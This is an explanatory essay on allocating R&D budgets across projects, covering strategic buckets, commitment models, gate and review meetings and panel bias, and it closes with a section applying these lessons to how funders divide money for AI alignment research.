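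Cooper and colleagues consider this method easier than buckets and less demanding for managers. It also lets managers see how much each correction lowers the portfolio's estimated value. In the six-project example, the first ranking contains no platform projects. Replacing the weakest maintenance project with the better platform project lowers the estimated value by $1 million, and replacing another maintenance project with the other platform project lowers it by a further $6 million. Managers could reasonably accept the first change and refuse the second, whereas a team that had already reserved half the budget for platform projects would make both.

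However, managers can ignore a check against the strategy more easily than a reserved budget. By the time they compare the list with the strategy, every project above the funding cutoff has a high score and probably a supporter at the meeting.

### How long the firm commits its money

A firm may have reason to reserve money for bold projects even if all its estimates are right. *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio* (Chao and Kavadias, 2008) compares incremental and radical innovation and argues that the best choice depends on how long the firm commits its money.

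In their model, a firm commits to a programme for m periods. In each period it pays a cost c and has a probability p of achieving a success worth V. If it fails, it tries again in the next period, and the programme ends with the first success. Leaving out discounting, the formula is:

Expected value = (pV − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ) ÷ p

Here pV − c is the expected profit from one attempt. The rest of the formula is the expected number of attempts before the programme succeeds or runs out of time.

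Chao and Kavadias assume that incremental innovation is cheaper, more likely to succeed and more profitable per attempt, while radical innovation has the larger prize. Suppose an incremental programme costs $1 million a year and has a 50% chance each year of a success worth $10 million. A radical one costs $2 million a year and has a 10% chance each year of a success worth $40 million. The expected values, in millions of dollars, are:

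| Years committed | Incremental programme | Radical programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The incremental programme will probably succeed within two years, after which it will bring no further gains. The radical programme needs a five-year commitment to overtake it. Managers who compared the two on the next year's expected profit would always choose the incremental programme, so the radical one would never get its five years. A bucket that managers cannot take money from at the annual review would give the radical programme that time.

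Chao and Kavadias prove that the radical programme needs a longer commitment if its cost rises, if its prize or chance of success falls, or if the incremental programme becomes more attractive. In the example, raising the radical programme's cost from $2 million to $3 million a year increases the commitment it needs from 5 years to 16. Few firms could estimate the cost of radical research accurately enough to tell those two cases apart.

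In another version of the model, a new technology or a change in the market can interrupt a programme and force the firm to start again. Suppose this disruption would come two years into a ten-year commitment. With the figures above, the incremental programme is then the better choice if the chance of disruption exceeds about 70%.

Chao and Kavadias distinguish this instability from complexity, meaning the number of unknown links among the technical and market factors that determine a product's performance. To study both, they simulated products with 15 attributes, each with two possible settings. Across 6,075 combinations, they varied how many attributes a team could change at once, how many interacted and how often the environment changed. Complexity can be a reason for radical search, because when attributes interact, a team that changes one at a time may get stuck with a design that can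 be improved only by changing several together.

The model's main result depends heavily on assuming that a programme ends with its first success. If the incremental team could begin an equally good improvement after each success, it would earn an average of $4 million a year. The radical team would earn $2 million a year on the same terms, so it would not be the better choice however long the commitment. The theory therefore best supports a radical bucket where good improvements are running out, as they might be for a mature product, and gives little support for one in a unit with many profitable improvements still to make.

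Chao and Kavadias also consider a firm that can revise its choice in every period before a fixed deadline. It should switch at most once, from radical to incremental innovation, as the deadline approaches. In the example, the radical programme is the right choice whenever at least three years remain. Reviewing the choice every year would therefore do no harm, provided managers considered all the remaining years. The bucket is useful mainly for managers who would otherwise look only one year ahead.

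### Who decides how much each project gets

A firm with buckets still has to decide who sets the budget for each project. Senior managers can set it themselves (a top-down process) or let the project manager set it (a bottom-up process). *Strategic Resource Allocation* (Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias, 2015) analyses this choice mathematically. It assumes that project managers know more about their projects than senior managers do, so in a bottom-up process senior managers give up control in return for better information.

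Suppose a coating will cost $3 million to develop if the chemistry is easy and $6 million if it is hard, and only the project manager knows which it is. If senior managers set the budget, they have to guess. If the project manager sets it, the budget can match the work, but the project manager has little reason to ask for only $3 million if waste has no consequences. A penalty for failure gives the project manager a reason to spend carefully, though too harsh a penalty may discourage the project altogether.

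Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias vary how much more project managers know than senior managers, how heavily the firm penalizes project managers for failure, and how challenging the initiative is. They find that bottom-up processes help with more challenging initiatives, but that no process is best in every case. Heavier penalties can lead the firm to choose a narrower scope and turn down profitable initiatives. They also make strategic buckets effective, and can allow a firm with buckets to allocate resources as well as it could if senior managers had all the information.

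On this theory, buckets work best in firms that hold managers responsible for failures, but such firms may also get fewer bold proposals. Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias examine that problem further in *Organizational Enablers for NPD Portfolio Selection*, which models two managers from different departments working on one initiative. Each manager receives a share of the profit if the initiative succeeds, and a penalty proportional to the loss, such as a slower career, if it fails. The managers weigh the initiative as the firm would only if the profit share and the penalty rate are nearly equal. For example, if the penalty is equivalent to 1% of the loss, each manager needs about 1% of the profit. With a smaller share, they would reject some initiatives that the firm should want.

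A bucket for radical projects may therefore stay empty because nobody dares to propose one. *Organizational Enablers* contrasts two pharmaceutical companies that reorganized their R&D in the early 2000s. Wyeth centralized decisions about resources and introduced arguably harsher incentives, and its number of new drug applications fell. GlaxoSmithKline gave more control to the scientists closest to the work. It had two products in late-stage development when the reorganization began and 34 drugs and vaccines eight years later. Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias warn against attributing these outcomes to the reorganizations. The companies could have differed in many other ways, so the contrast illustrates the theory without providing much evidence for it.

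### The 70-20-10 rule

The best-known guideline for sizing the buckets comes from *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio*, a 2012 *Harvard Business Review* article by the consultants Bansi Nagji and Geoff Tuff. It assigns 70% of innovation spending to core work, which improves existing products for existing customers. Adjacent work, which takes the company into businesses that are new to it, gets 20%, and transformational work, which aims at markets that barely exist yet, gets 10%.

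Nagji and Tuff report that industrial, technology and consumer-goods companies with roughly this split tended to have price-to-earnings ratios 10% to 20% higher than their competitors'. This is a weak basis for a rule, because good growth prospects could explain both the higher ratios and the split. Investors pay more for a dollar of earnings when they expect a company to grow, and a company with good prospects has more transformational ideas and more money to spend on them. *Developing a Product Innovation Technology Strategy* (2017) reports that 41.4% of top performers but only 15.4% of poor performers use buckets, a finding with the same problem.

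Nagji and Tuff also report that the long-term returns from innovation tend to be the reverse of the spending, with about 70% coming from transformational work and 10% from core work. These figures imply that a dollar of transformational spending returned 49 times as much as a dollar of core spending. They make more sense as averages that depend on a few very large successes, in which case they are little help in predicting what a typical company would gain by changing its split. If the next dollar spent on each earned the same returns, the rule would be bad advice, because companies should spend far more than 10% on transformational work.

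"Managing Your Innovation Portfolio" does not recommend the same split for every company. Its examples include a consumer-goods company with 2% in transformational work and a technology company with 15%. This makes the rule more reasonable but less useful, because each unit still has to work out its own split.

The rule also doesn't suit small budgets. A unit with $20 million would have $2 million for transformational work, less than half the cost of one $5 million project from the earlier example. With $50 million, it could fund one such project at a time. If each had a one-in-five chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that the first four all failed. A large company can spread its 10% over many projects, but a business unit may have to choose between giving transformational work a larger share and not funding it at all.

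### The case for open competition

Cooper and colleagues report an opposing view that every project should compete for every dollar. If every cost-reduction project is better than every new-product project, cost reduction should get all the money. The merits of the projects would then determine the split between types of work, and nobody would have to set it in advance.

This avoids several problems with buckets. In the example with four buckets, every new product for line B gets funded, however weak it is, because the bucket holds more money than the candidates need. Buckets also give project teams a reason to misdescribe their work. A team whose product upgrade ranks fifth among maintenance projects may call it a platform if the platform bucket has money left. Shares that managers set in January may also be wrong by June if a competitor has entered one market or a laboratory has had an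 unexpected result.

Open competition requires a measure that works for every type of project. *Resource redeployment* (2026) argues that a company's performance measures can make it easier or harder to compare the uses of a resource in different parts of the business. Its organizational structure and who has the right to decide can also affect whether it moves resources to a better use. A unit that judges maintenance by payback time and research by the number of patents cannot rank the two on one list. If it used payback time for everything, maintenance would nearly always win.

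Cooper and Edgett describe a form of open competition that they think suits software and electronics firms, whose markets change quickly. About four times a year, all projects past an early gate compete for resources. Managers then check the resulting list for balance and fit with strategy, and replace some projects if it falls short. This check makes the method closer to the Royal Bank's than to a pure contest between projects.

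Firms that keep their buckets can still test them by comparing the weakest project funded in each bucket with the best project left out of another. In the six-project example, the 50% bucket funds a platform project with an estimated value of $6 million, while a maintenance project with the same cost and an estimated value of $12 million goes unfunded. That makes sense only if managers believe the platform project is worth at least twice its estimate or has a benefit the estimate leaves out. If none of them would defend that belief, they should move the money to the maintenance project.

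### Buckets and diversification

Cooper and Edgett compare a balanced set of R&D projects to an investment fund whose manager mixes risky shares with safer ones and spreads the money over several industries. In a mean-variance model, the benefit of spreading money depends on how the returns move together, which the labels on budget buckets may not reflect. Dividing a budget into buckets is therefore not diversification in that sense, although it looks similar.

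Suppose a unit splits its budget equally between two buckets, and the return on each has a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation of the return on the whole budget is about 14% if the two returns are uncorrelated, but 19.5% if their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both buckets depend on the housing market.

A bucket can also increase risk. If returns on maintenance projects have a standard deviation of 10% and returns on platform projects one of 60%, moving half of an all-maintenance budget into platforms raises the standard deviation from 10% to about 30%, even if the two are uncorrelated. Managers may have good reasons to accept the added risk, such as a higher expected return or the chance to preserve a market that would otherwise disappear.

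A unit that wants its buckets to reduce risk should group projects that could fail for the same reason. The coatings unit would then put its ship and wind-turbine coatings in one bucket, because both need the new resin, and cap that bucket's share of the budget.

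## How project decisions are made in meetings

Managers move people between projects in meetings, where they can follow a ranked list or set of buckets, change it, or approve everything in it. Cooper and Edgett describe some firms that allocate people and money at gates, one project at a time, and others that do so at portfolio reviews, where managers consider all the projects together.

### Firms where gates decide

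In firms that make project decisions at gate meetings, managers first judge each project against fixed standards, such as a minimum score, and either pass it or kill it. They then compare a passing project with the lists of active and waiting projects and choose between Go and Hold. If they choose Go, they assign the project its people and money at the meeting. Managers may check whether the project would improve the portfolio's balance, but they do not reopen decisions about other projects. Firms also review the whole portfolio once or twice a year to check that the gates are working, and some look only at totals in this review, not at individual projects.

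Reviewing projects one at a time lets managers examine each one thoroughly, but the order in which projects arrive can matter more than their merit. Suppose the coatings unit has ten chemists free in March, when a project that needs eight of them reaches its gate with a score of 6.0. It passes and gets the chemists because nothing better is waiting. In April, a project with a score of 8.0 also needs eight chemists, but only two are left. If managers can discuss only the April project, they have to put it on hold.

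### Firms where portfolio reviews decide

In firms that make decisions at reviews, managers would consider both projects at the next quarterly meeting. They keep the must-do projects, which are those the strategy requires and those that are well advanced and still good. They then vote on which others to drop, rank the rest, often by forced ranking, and fund them in order until the people or money run out. At the later gates, managers mainly check a project's schedule, budget and quality of work, although they can still kill it there.

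Managers told Cooper and Edgett that priorities are easier to set when all projects are reviewed together. But such a meeting can take several days each quarter and still leave little time for each project. If managers spend two eight-hour days on 40 projects, each gets 24 minutes. Many managers also think a team should be present to defend its project or supply new information before anyone kills it, and the team's attendance is easier to arrange at a gate meeting.

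Cooper and Edgett recommend this arrangement for fast-changing markets, and gates for large firms in mature businesses. The advice is plausible, since a list of projects that hardly changes does not need a new ranking every three months. But they do not compare the results of firms that used each arrangement.

### When the two meetings disagree

Most firms hold both gate meetings and reviews, and in some of the firms that Cooper and colleagues interviewed, different people ran them and used somewhat different criteria. A gate panel might pass the wind-turbine coating because it clears the minimum score, and a review might stop it a few weeks later because it ranks ninth and the unit has staff for eight projects. Both decisions could be correct, since the panel judges the project on its own and the review compares it with others, but the team would lose its approval without having done anything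 wrong.

In other firms, either the gate meetings or the reviews worked, but not both. Some firms never stopped a project at a gate and relied on reviews to remove weak ones. Others had effective gates but rarely compared all their projects with one another, so nobody noticed if the approved projects were all of one type.

Cooper and colleagues suggest using the same scoring model at gate meetings and reviews, and using the reviews to adjust the gates. For example, if managers find too few platform projects at a review, they could add half a point to every platform project's score at later gates. Cooper and colleagues also treat a large number of Go and Kill decisions at a review as a sign that the gates are failing. That is a fair test for a firm that is supposed to make these decisions at gates, but not for a software company that deliberately makes them at reviews.

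### Why firms run too many projects

Stopping some projects early can prevent overload. Suppose a unit has 16 teams and starts ten projects a year, each needing two years of work by a full team. If it never stops a project, it takes on 20 team-years of work a year but can do only 16, so its backlog grows by four team-years every year. If it stops half of the projects after six months, it takes on only 12.5 team-years a year and has spare capacity.

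A firm often stops too few projects at gate reviews because more projects meet the criteria than the firm can pay for. Killing a project that meets the criteria feels wasteful, and someone in the room probably proposed it. Putting it on hold is easier because it offends nobody and money might become available later. Some of the firms had far more projects on hold than active ones.

When English China Clay introduced its stage-gate process, projects piled up at the entrance to development until more were waiting than active. The company then limited holds to three months, after which managers had to fund the project or kill it. Cooper and colleagues report that the rule made managers more selective and led them to look for extra resources for good projects that were about to be killed.

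Three months is a strict limit. A unit with eight active projects that each last two years finishes one every three months on average, so about one place would open before a waiting project reached the limit. The rule keeps the hold list short enough for the firm to work through, but a good project may be dropped because it arrived at a bad time. Searching for extra resources can also defeat the purpose if managers borrow people from projects that are already short of staff. Cooper and colleagues do not report whether the company's products did better afterwards.

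A capacity analysis can show managers how far they have overcommitted. They rank the active projects, estimate how many days of work each needs from each department in the coming month, and add up the days from the top of the list down. Here is an invented example for the coatings unit:

| Rank | Project | Chemists' days, running total | Marketing days, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster-drying house paint | 30 | 10 |
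| 2 | Coating for ship hulls | 60 | 18 |
| 3 | Cheaper pigment | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | Coating for wind-turbine blades | 95 | 34 |
| 5 | New colours of house paint | 100 | 46 |
| | Days available | 100 | 30 |

The unit has enough chemists for all five projects, but it runs out of marketing staff time at the fourth. A dollar budget would not show this shortage. The size of the marketing department would not show it either, because day-to-day work is likely to take up 90% of a marketing group's time, by Cooper and Edgett's estimate. They report that firms usually discover they have too many projects, often by a factor of two or three.

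Managers can also work backwards from their sales goals. If a unit wants two successful new products a year, and a project entering development has a 25% chance of success, the unit has to start developing eight a year. Often it doesn't have enough people for that, and must lower the goal or find more staff.

Clear priorities seem to help firms keep their portfolios balanced. *An Empirical Exploration of the Antecedents and Outcomes of NPD Portfolio Success*, by Kester, Hultink and Griffin, is another account of the survey of 189 Dutch firms. It reports that clear priorities were the most important predictor of a balanced portfolio. The balance score included whether the firm had the right number of projects for its resources. Causation could also run the other way, because it is easier to keep priorities clear with eight projects than with thirty.

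Priorities matter even among projects that already have a Go decision. The chemical company Hoechst regularly gave a few of its active projects as many people as they could use, to finish them as soon as possible. A firm that sorts its projects only into active, on hold and dead has no basis for choosing which active projects to staff this way.

### Whether a funded project can lose its money to a better one

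The firms that Cooper and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to stop a project that was still good when a better one came along, though nearly everyone agrees that a firm should stop a project that has gone bad.

Some firms moved people freely between projects, arguing that managers cannot make the best use of their resources if they have to keep last year's commitments. Others kept their commitments, partly for morale and partly because stopping and restarting work wastes time. New projects also tend to look better than half-finished ones, so a firm that always moved its people to the most attractive project might never finish anything.

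Managers can roughly correct for this by taking a quarter off the estimated value of a new proposal, in line with the early fall at Philips. If the coatings unit has a half-finished project worth $10 million and a new proposal valued at $12 million, the proposal is probably worth about $9 million. Even if the new project were still worth more after the correction, the difference would have to cover the cost of switching. The current project also needs less money to finish, which favours it further.

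Cooper and colleagues found that firms with long projects tended to keep their commitments, while those with short projects and fast-changing markets tended to move people between projects. A better explanation than project length is that fast-changing markets alter the value of projects more often, and that a software developer can switch projects more easily than a chemist with half-finished trials. Project length alone would suggest the opposite pattern, because a new project can wait three months for a team to finish much more easily than it can wait five years.

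The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Firms that make decisions at quarterly reviews put well-advanced projects that are still good on a must-do list, so these projects don't have to compete with others. A firm that keeps its commitments can still release money one stage at a time, promising a team funding only until its next gate.

### What researchers saw in the meetings

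John Christiansen and Claus Varnes of Copenhagen Business School were the first researchers allowed to observe a decision meeting on product development at a large company, according to the school's *Rational product development?*. They saw power games, politics and emotions affect the decisions. Managers often knew too little about the projects and often did not fully use what they knew.

In *What attracts decision makers' attention?*, Bentzen, Christiansen and Varnes (2011) summarize observations that Christiansen and Varnes published in 2008 as showing that managers sometimes made "appropriate decisions rather than rational ones". Managers making an appropriate decision ask what a person in their position is expected to do, rather than comparing the consequences of the options, as they would for a rational decision. A research director might support the self-cleaning coating because research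 directors are supposed to defend bold science, whatever the coating's expected commercial value.

Kester, Griffin and colleagues (2009), in *An Integrated Model of Portfolio Decision-Making Processes*, studied four firms: an American and a European food company, an American maker of medical devices and a European financial services company. They conducted 75 interviews, observed 13 meetings and read company documents. They published a fuller account in 2011. They found three ways of reaching decisions, which firms combined:

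- With evidence, managers present technical, financial and market facts and debate the assumptions behind them.
- With power, individuals or departments struggle to get what they want, sometimes at the company's expense.
- With opinion, managers rely on experience and an overall feeling about the project.

Firms relied more on evidence when their departments worked closely together, questioned the risks and had direct contact with customers. In the coatings unit, for example, a chemist who has talked to shipyards might be able to tell the finance director why a sales forecast is too high.

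Kester and colleagues do not think evidence is always the best basis for a decision. Forecasts are incomplete and partly wrong, and collecting them and agreeing on what they mean takes time. Experienced managers may judge well without them, and a powerful executive who has the firm's interests at heart can get a decision made quickly. This defence of opinion and power is reasonable, but it depends on managers being expert and well-meaning, which people in the meeting may be unable to tell. The study was designed to build a theory and did not compare the products that resulted from each kind of decision. The researchers observed only one meeting at the financial company.

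These observations help explain why the BMW group kept its model's table of projects and criteria but did not keep the solver. People can use the table to argue about which projects to choose, which they cannot do if the solver has already computed the portfolio.

### How panels treated novel projects

*Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) uses a firm's records of the projects it turned down, which researchers can rarely obtain. The firm was a large engineering consultancy whose employees could apply for research money. Eight panels of senior managers and leading engineers judged the applications. Of 556 applications from 2006 to 2008, 244 received full funding, 186 received partial funding and 126 received none. The projects were small, with those funded in 2008 averaging less than $25,000.

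The researchers measured an application's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in employees' descriptions of their own expertise. They searched each application for 574 technical keywords and counted every possible pair of those they found. An application that combined acoustics with environmental sustainability would score high. The average score was 0.23.

Panels granted the largest share of the requested money to projects with a novelty of about 0.26, close to the average. A project at 0.38, more novel than 90% of the others, would be expected to receive only about two percentage points less than one at 0.26. The few projects with far higher novelty received a much smaller share.

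Criscuolo and colleagues then tested whether the panel's workload and location made a difference. They measured workload by the total length of the other proposals at the same meeting. The table shows rough effects on the share of requested money awarded, in percentage points, calculated from their estimates. A busy panel is one whose workload was one standard deviation above average, or about 1.8 times the average amount of text.

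| Novelty of the project | Effect of a busy panel | Effect of sharing an office with a panel member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (lower than three-quarters of projects) | −8 | +10 |
| 0.23 (average) | −6 | +5 |
| 0.38 (higher than 90% of projects) | −8 | −3 |
| 0.50 | −14 | −10 |

Criscuolo and colleagues conclude that busy panels favour novel projects less because unfamiliar ideas take more effort to judge. The level of novelty that panels favoured most fell from 0.44 to 0.33 when they were busy, among applicants who did not share an office with a panel member. But busy panels gave less funding to every kind of project, and projects with a novelty of 0.38 lost no more than those with a novelty of 0.14. For the 54% of applicants who did share an office with a panel member, the same estimates imply that the most favoured level rose from 0.15 to 0.22. The evidence that a heavy workload hurts novel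 projects more than others is therefore convincing only for the very few most novel ones.

A shared office helped the least novel projects most, and the advantage disappeared at a novelty of about 0.33. The researchers had expected the opposite, that panel members would give their office neighbours' novel ideas the benefit of the doubt. Panel members may have wanted to avoid looking biased, since everyone in the firm could see their decisions, or they may have feared for their reputation if a neighbour's risky project failed. The pattern is only weakly significant, and the negative figures in the last column could easily be due to chance. ESMT Berlin's *Innovation challenge* (2016), a summary for managers, nevertheless reports the original expectation as a finding.

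The summary also advises firms to limit the number of projects a panel sees, for example by calling a meeting whenever a fixed number of applications has arrived. This would give each application more attention but would not increase the budget, and some of the effect of a heavy workload may come from more projects competing for the same money.

Panels with more varied expertise treated the most novel projects, roughly the top tenth, more favorably. Nobody knows whether this helped the firm, because the researchers could not observe what the funded projects achieved. A panel that rejects very novel projects may be either too cautious or correct about their value.

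### Experiments on choosing a set of projects

In real meetings, politics is hard to separate from the difficulty of choosing projects. Schiffels, Fliedner and Kolisch (2018), in *Human Behavior in Project Portfolio Selection*, removed the politics by giving people a knapsack problem, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of projects within a limit. They tested whether people followed any of four rules of thumb drawn from business practice. One simple rule partly explained the choices, but people had trouble applying even it consistently because it strained their memory and attention. Basic decision support helped them follow the rule more closely and choose better sets.

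In an earlier conference paper, Fliedner, Schiffels and Kolisch, in *Behavioral Aspects of Project Portfolio Selection*, report that every participant consistently fell short of the best possible choice, under several versions of the task. An invented example gives an idea of what a simple rule can cost. Suppose a firm has $10 million and five candidates:

| Project | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
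| A | $7 million | $20 million |
| B | $5 million | $16 million |
| C | $5 million | $15 million |
| D | $3 million | $8 million |
| E | $2 million | $3 million |

The best set is B and C, worth $31 million. Choosing the most valuable project first and then whatever still fits gives A and D, worth $28 million, 10% less. Choosing the cheapest projects first gives E, D and B, worth $27 million, 13% less. Ranking by value per dollar gives the best set here, but it takes five divisions. Few people could do that in their heads for 40 projects, but a spreadsheet does it at once.

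Losses of this size are smaller than many forecasting errors, so a firm should not expect a better selection rule to make up for poor estimates. But the spreadsheet costs almost nothing, and its benefit does not depend on anyone's skill in a meeting.

How a firm groups its projects into buckets can also affect what people choose. In *Project portfolio selection with strategic buckets*, Fügener et al. (2025) asked people to divide budgets in situations where a rational person would have put everything into the one type of project that suited their attitude to risk. Participants tended instead to spread the money evenly among the buckets, and among the types of project within each bucket. The pattern held across different groups of participants and ways of choosing. If managers do the same, a unit with one bucket for maintenance and one for platforms would give platforms half the budget. Splitting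 platforms into three buckets would raise their share to three-quarters, even if the projects stayed the same.

### What a formal process adds when the numbers are weak

A firm can gain from a formal process for ranking projects even if the estimates behind the ranking are worthless. Suppose a unit has 16 projects and enough staff for eight, and each project takes a year with a full team. If the unit runs all 16 at once with half-sized teams, they all finish after two years. If it picks eight at random and staffs them fully while the others wait, those eight finish after one year and the rest still finish after two. If each product earns $1 million a year, finishing eight of them a year earlier gains the unit $8 million.

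The gain comes from the limit on active projects, which managers find hard to keep without a rule for deciding which projects wait. Even a ranking only slightly better than chance adds to the gain, because the better projects then tend to go first. Waiting also helps if the unit reviews the second eight projects before starting them, since some may have lost their market by then and can be dropped at little cost.

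A firm's review process exists only on paper if managers hold every gate meeting on schedule but approve every project, as some companies have done. To check for this, a firm can count the projects its managers stopped in the past year and compare the work they approved with the people available to do it.

A formal process can also leave a record of what managers believed when they decided. The engineering consultancy kept its rejected applications, which let Criscuolo and colleagues study them, but it had few established measures of what its research projects achieved. If it had recorded the results of funded projects, it could have compared the novel ones with the familiar ones to find out whether its panels were too cautious.

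## What the record implies for funding AI alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as work on methods for making AI do what people intend without causing harm, and for keeping people in control of it. It announces grants in fields as different as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Alignment research mostly produces knowledge that anyone can use, so a project's sales, if any, are a poor measure of its value. Foundations, governments and wealthy individuals therefore pay for much of the work.

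AI safety funders' budgets have grown quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated table of funders, puts AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. For 2026, it also lists $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million for Macroscopic. AI safety also includes policy and security, so only part of this money goes to alignment research.

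### Grantmakers and panels

Coefficient Giving relies on the judgement of individual grantmakers. One of them investigates a proposal, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder has cut steps from this process to move faster. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is up to 16% of the year's planned spending, so the funder's judgement about one team can matter more than how it ranks dozens of small proposals.

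Coefficient Giving is limited more by staff than by money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that they closed an open call for proposals to free people for strategy and headhunting. According to the bulletin, 70 staff work on AI safety there, so each would handle about $14 million in 2026.

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of governments, companies and charities, works more like a stage-gate process. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes two stages. Applicants first send a short outline, which reviewers judge on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. Applicants who pass spend four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor. A panel that excludes the sponsors then assesses the full application, and funders may also score it by their own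 criteria. Keeping sponsors off the panel has the same purpose as SmithKline Beecham's separation of valuing projects from choosing them.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so reviewers based most rejections on outlines, for which the timetable allowed one week. Teams receive their money monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. The round awarded over £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

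### How the S-process computes grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a formula to divide the money. Its S-process (short for "simulation process") turns evaluators' stated values into recommended grants for Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supplies the funds. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Recipients included policy, journalism and biosecurity groups as well as alignment researchers. The process has seven steps:

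1. Organisations apply. Over 95% of those evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, an early payment that guarantees an evaluation, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.
2. The evaluators, called recommenders, declare conflicts of interest and study the applications. Twelve people did this in 2025.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each organisation, showing the value of one more dollar at every level of funding. The curve can never rise, and it reaches zero where more money would be useless.
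4. The recommenders look at where they disagree most, discuss those cases and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each one direct another dollar.
6. Software gives each dollar to the recommender who is highest on Tallinn's curves at that point, and then to the organisation that is highest on that recommender's curves, until the money runs out.
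7. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose one recommender has $1 million to direct and draws straight lines for three research groups. The value of the next dollar to a group is then:

Value of the next dollar = a × (1 − x/b)

Here a is the value of the first dollar, b is the amount at which more money becomes useless, and x is the amount the group has already received.

| Group | a | b | Grant |
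|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception by AI models | 10 | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 5 | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Theory | 3 | $1 million | $0 |

At these amounts, the next dollar is worth 4 if it goes to either of the first two groups, while the theory group's first dollar is worth only 3, so by the recommender's figures no other division of the $1 million is worth more. Doubling all three values of a would leave the grants unchanged, so the recommender only has to judge how the groups compare and doesn't need a unit for measuring the benefits of alignment research.

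A second recommender has $500,000 and sees no value in the interpretability work. This recommender values the first dollar to the theory group at 10 and the first dollar to the deception tests at 4, with both values falling steadily to zero at $1 million. The whole $500,000 goes to theory, because even the last dollar is worth 5 there, more than the first would be worth to the deception tests. Theory ends up with more than interpretability, although the first recommender gave theory nothing.

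According to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund intends its funding system to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that every recommender is excited about. In 2025 one research group, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, received a recommendation of $1,014,000. All but $12,000 of it came from one track, a panel of three recommenders.

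This design may suit research, since people who must agree can easily reject an unfamiliar idea. The engineering consultancy's panels gave the few most novel projects a much smaller share of their requested funding. But one person's enthusiasm can be mistaken. If twelve people estimate a project's value with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.6 standard deviations too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offsets this a little with a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. That recommender accounted for $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total.

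The S-process is a form of mathematical optimization, but it is less sensitive to errors than a mean-variance model can be. Suppose the first recommender enters 10 for interpretability when 5 is right. The grants change to $333,000 for the deception tests and $667,000 for interpretability, but the total value, calculated with the correct figures, falls by only about 7%. The loss is small because each extra dollar a group receives adds less value than the one before. However, the curves do not include covariances, so the calculation ignores the risk that several groups will fail for the same reason.

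### The argument from firms

An argument against letting formal models divide alignment money could run as follows:

1. Firms with money at stake seldom let optimizers allocate their research budgets.
2. They have good reasons, chiefly that the inputs are unreliable.
3. Alignment funders face the same conditions at least as strongly.
4. Formal models should therefore inform how alignment funders allocate money, and should not set the amounts.

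Much of the evidence that firms avoid optimizers is old. The interviews that covered the question most directly appeared in 1983 and 1997, and a few firms have adopted optimization models and kept them. Running a model was never the difficult part, so the fact that AI can now build and run one easily is a weak reason for funders to assume that a firm would choose differently today. The later surveys contain no sign that firms have changed their minds, although they hardly covered the question. A firm that ranks projects by productivity index is already doing a simple kind of optimization. It is therefore safe to say that firms rarely let a solver make the decision, but not that they avoid calculation.

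A useful method could stay rare among firms for a long time, even with money at stake. If optimizers raised profits a lot, the firms that used them should have pulled ahead, and others should have copied them. But that pressure is probably weak in R&D, because products take years to reach the market and a firm's profits depend on many other things.

We also don't know how good the firms' reasons are. Managers in three of Souder's five organizations rejected a model that would have improved on their own portfolios, perhaps to keep their discretion. Poor inputs are still a good reason to avoid a mean-variance model, but a weaker reason to avoid simpler models. Funders don't need to know what motivated the managers, because they can check how good their own inputs are.

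### How alignment research differs from product development

Unlike a firm with a product on sale, an alignment funder may never find out whether a grant helped, because it wants to influence how future AI systems behave, which many other things also affect. The Alignment Project requires a final report from each team, which shows whether the team did the work but not whether the grant helped.

Experts even disagree about whether whole fields have been worth funding. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised researchers who had taken on ambitious problems without success. A commenter, Buck, replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings in detail, had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. If informed people disagree about whether more work in a field is better than less, a funder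 can't settle the question by putting their average estimate into a model.

The value of a grant also depends on what other funders do. In the S-process example, suppose Coefficient Giving pays the full $1 million that the deception tests can use. The first recommender's money should then go to interpretability ($909,000) and theory ($91,000). If the recommender doesn't know about the outside grant, $600,000 goes to a group that has no use for it, even though every curve was right when the recommender drew it. A firm has this problem less often because it controls the whole budget of most of its projects.

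Funders can sometimes coordinate. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its process at the same time as Lightspeed Grants, which had similar applicants and the same largest funder, Tallinn. The fund attributed the overlapping amounts to Lightspeed to avoid counting them twice. Coordination is harder for funders that don't share a donor or a timetable.

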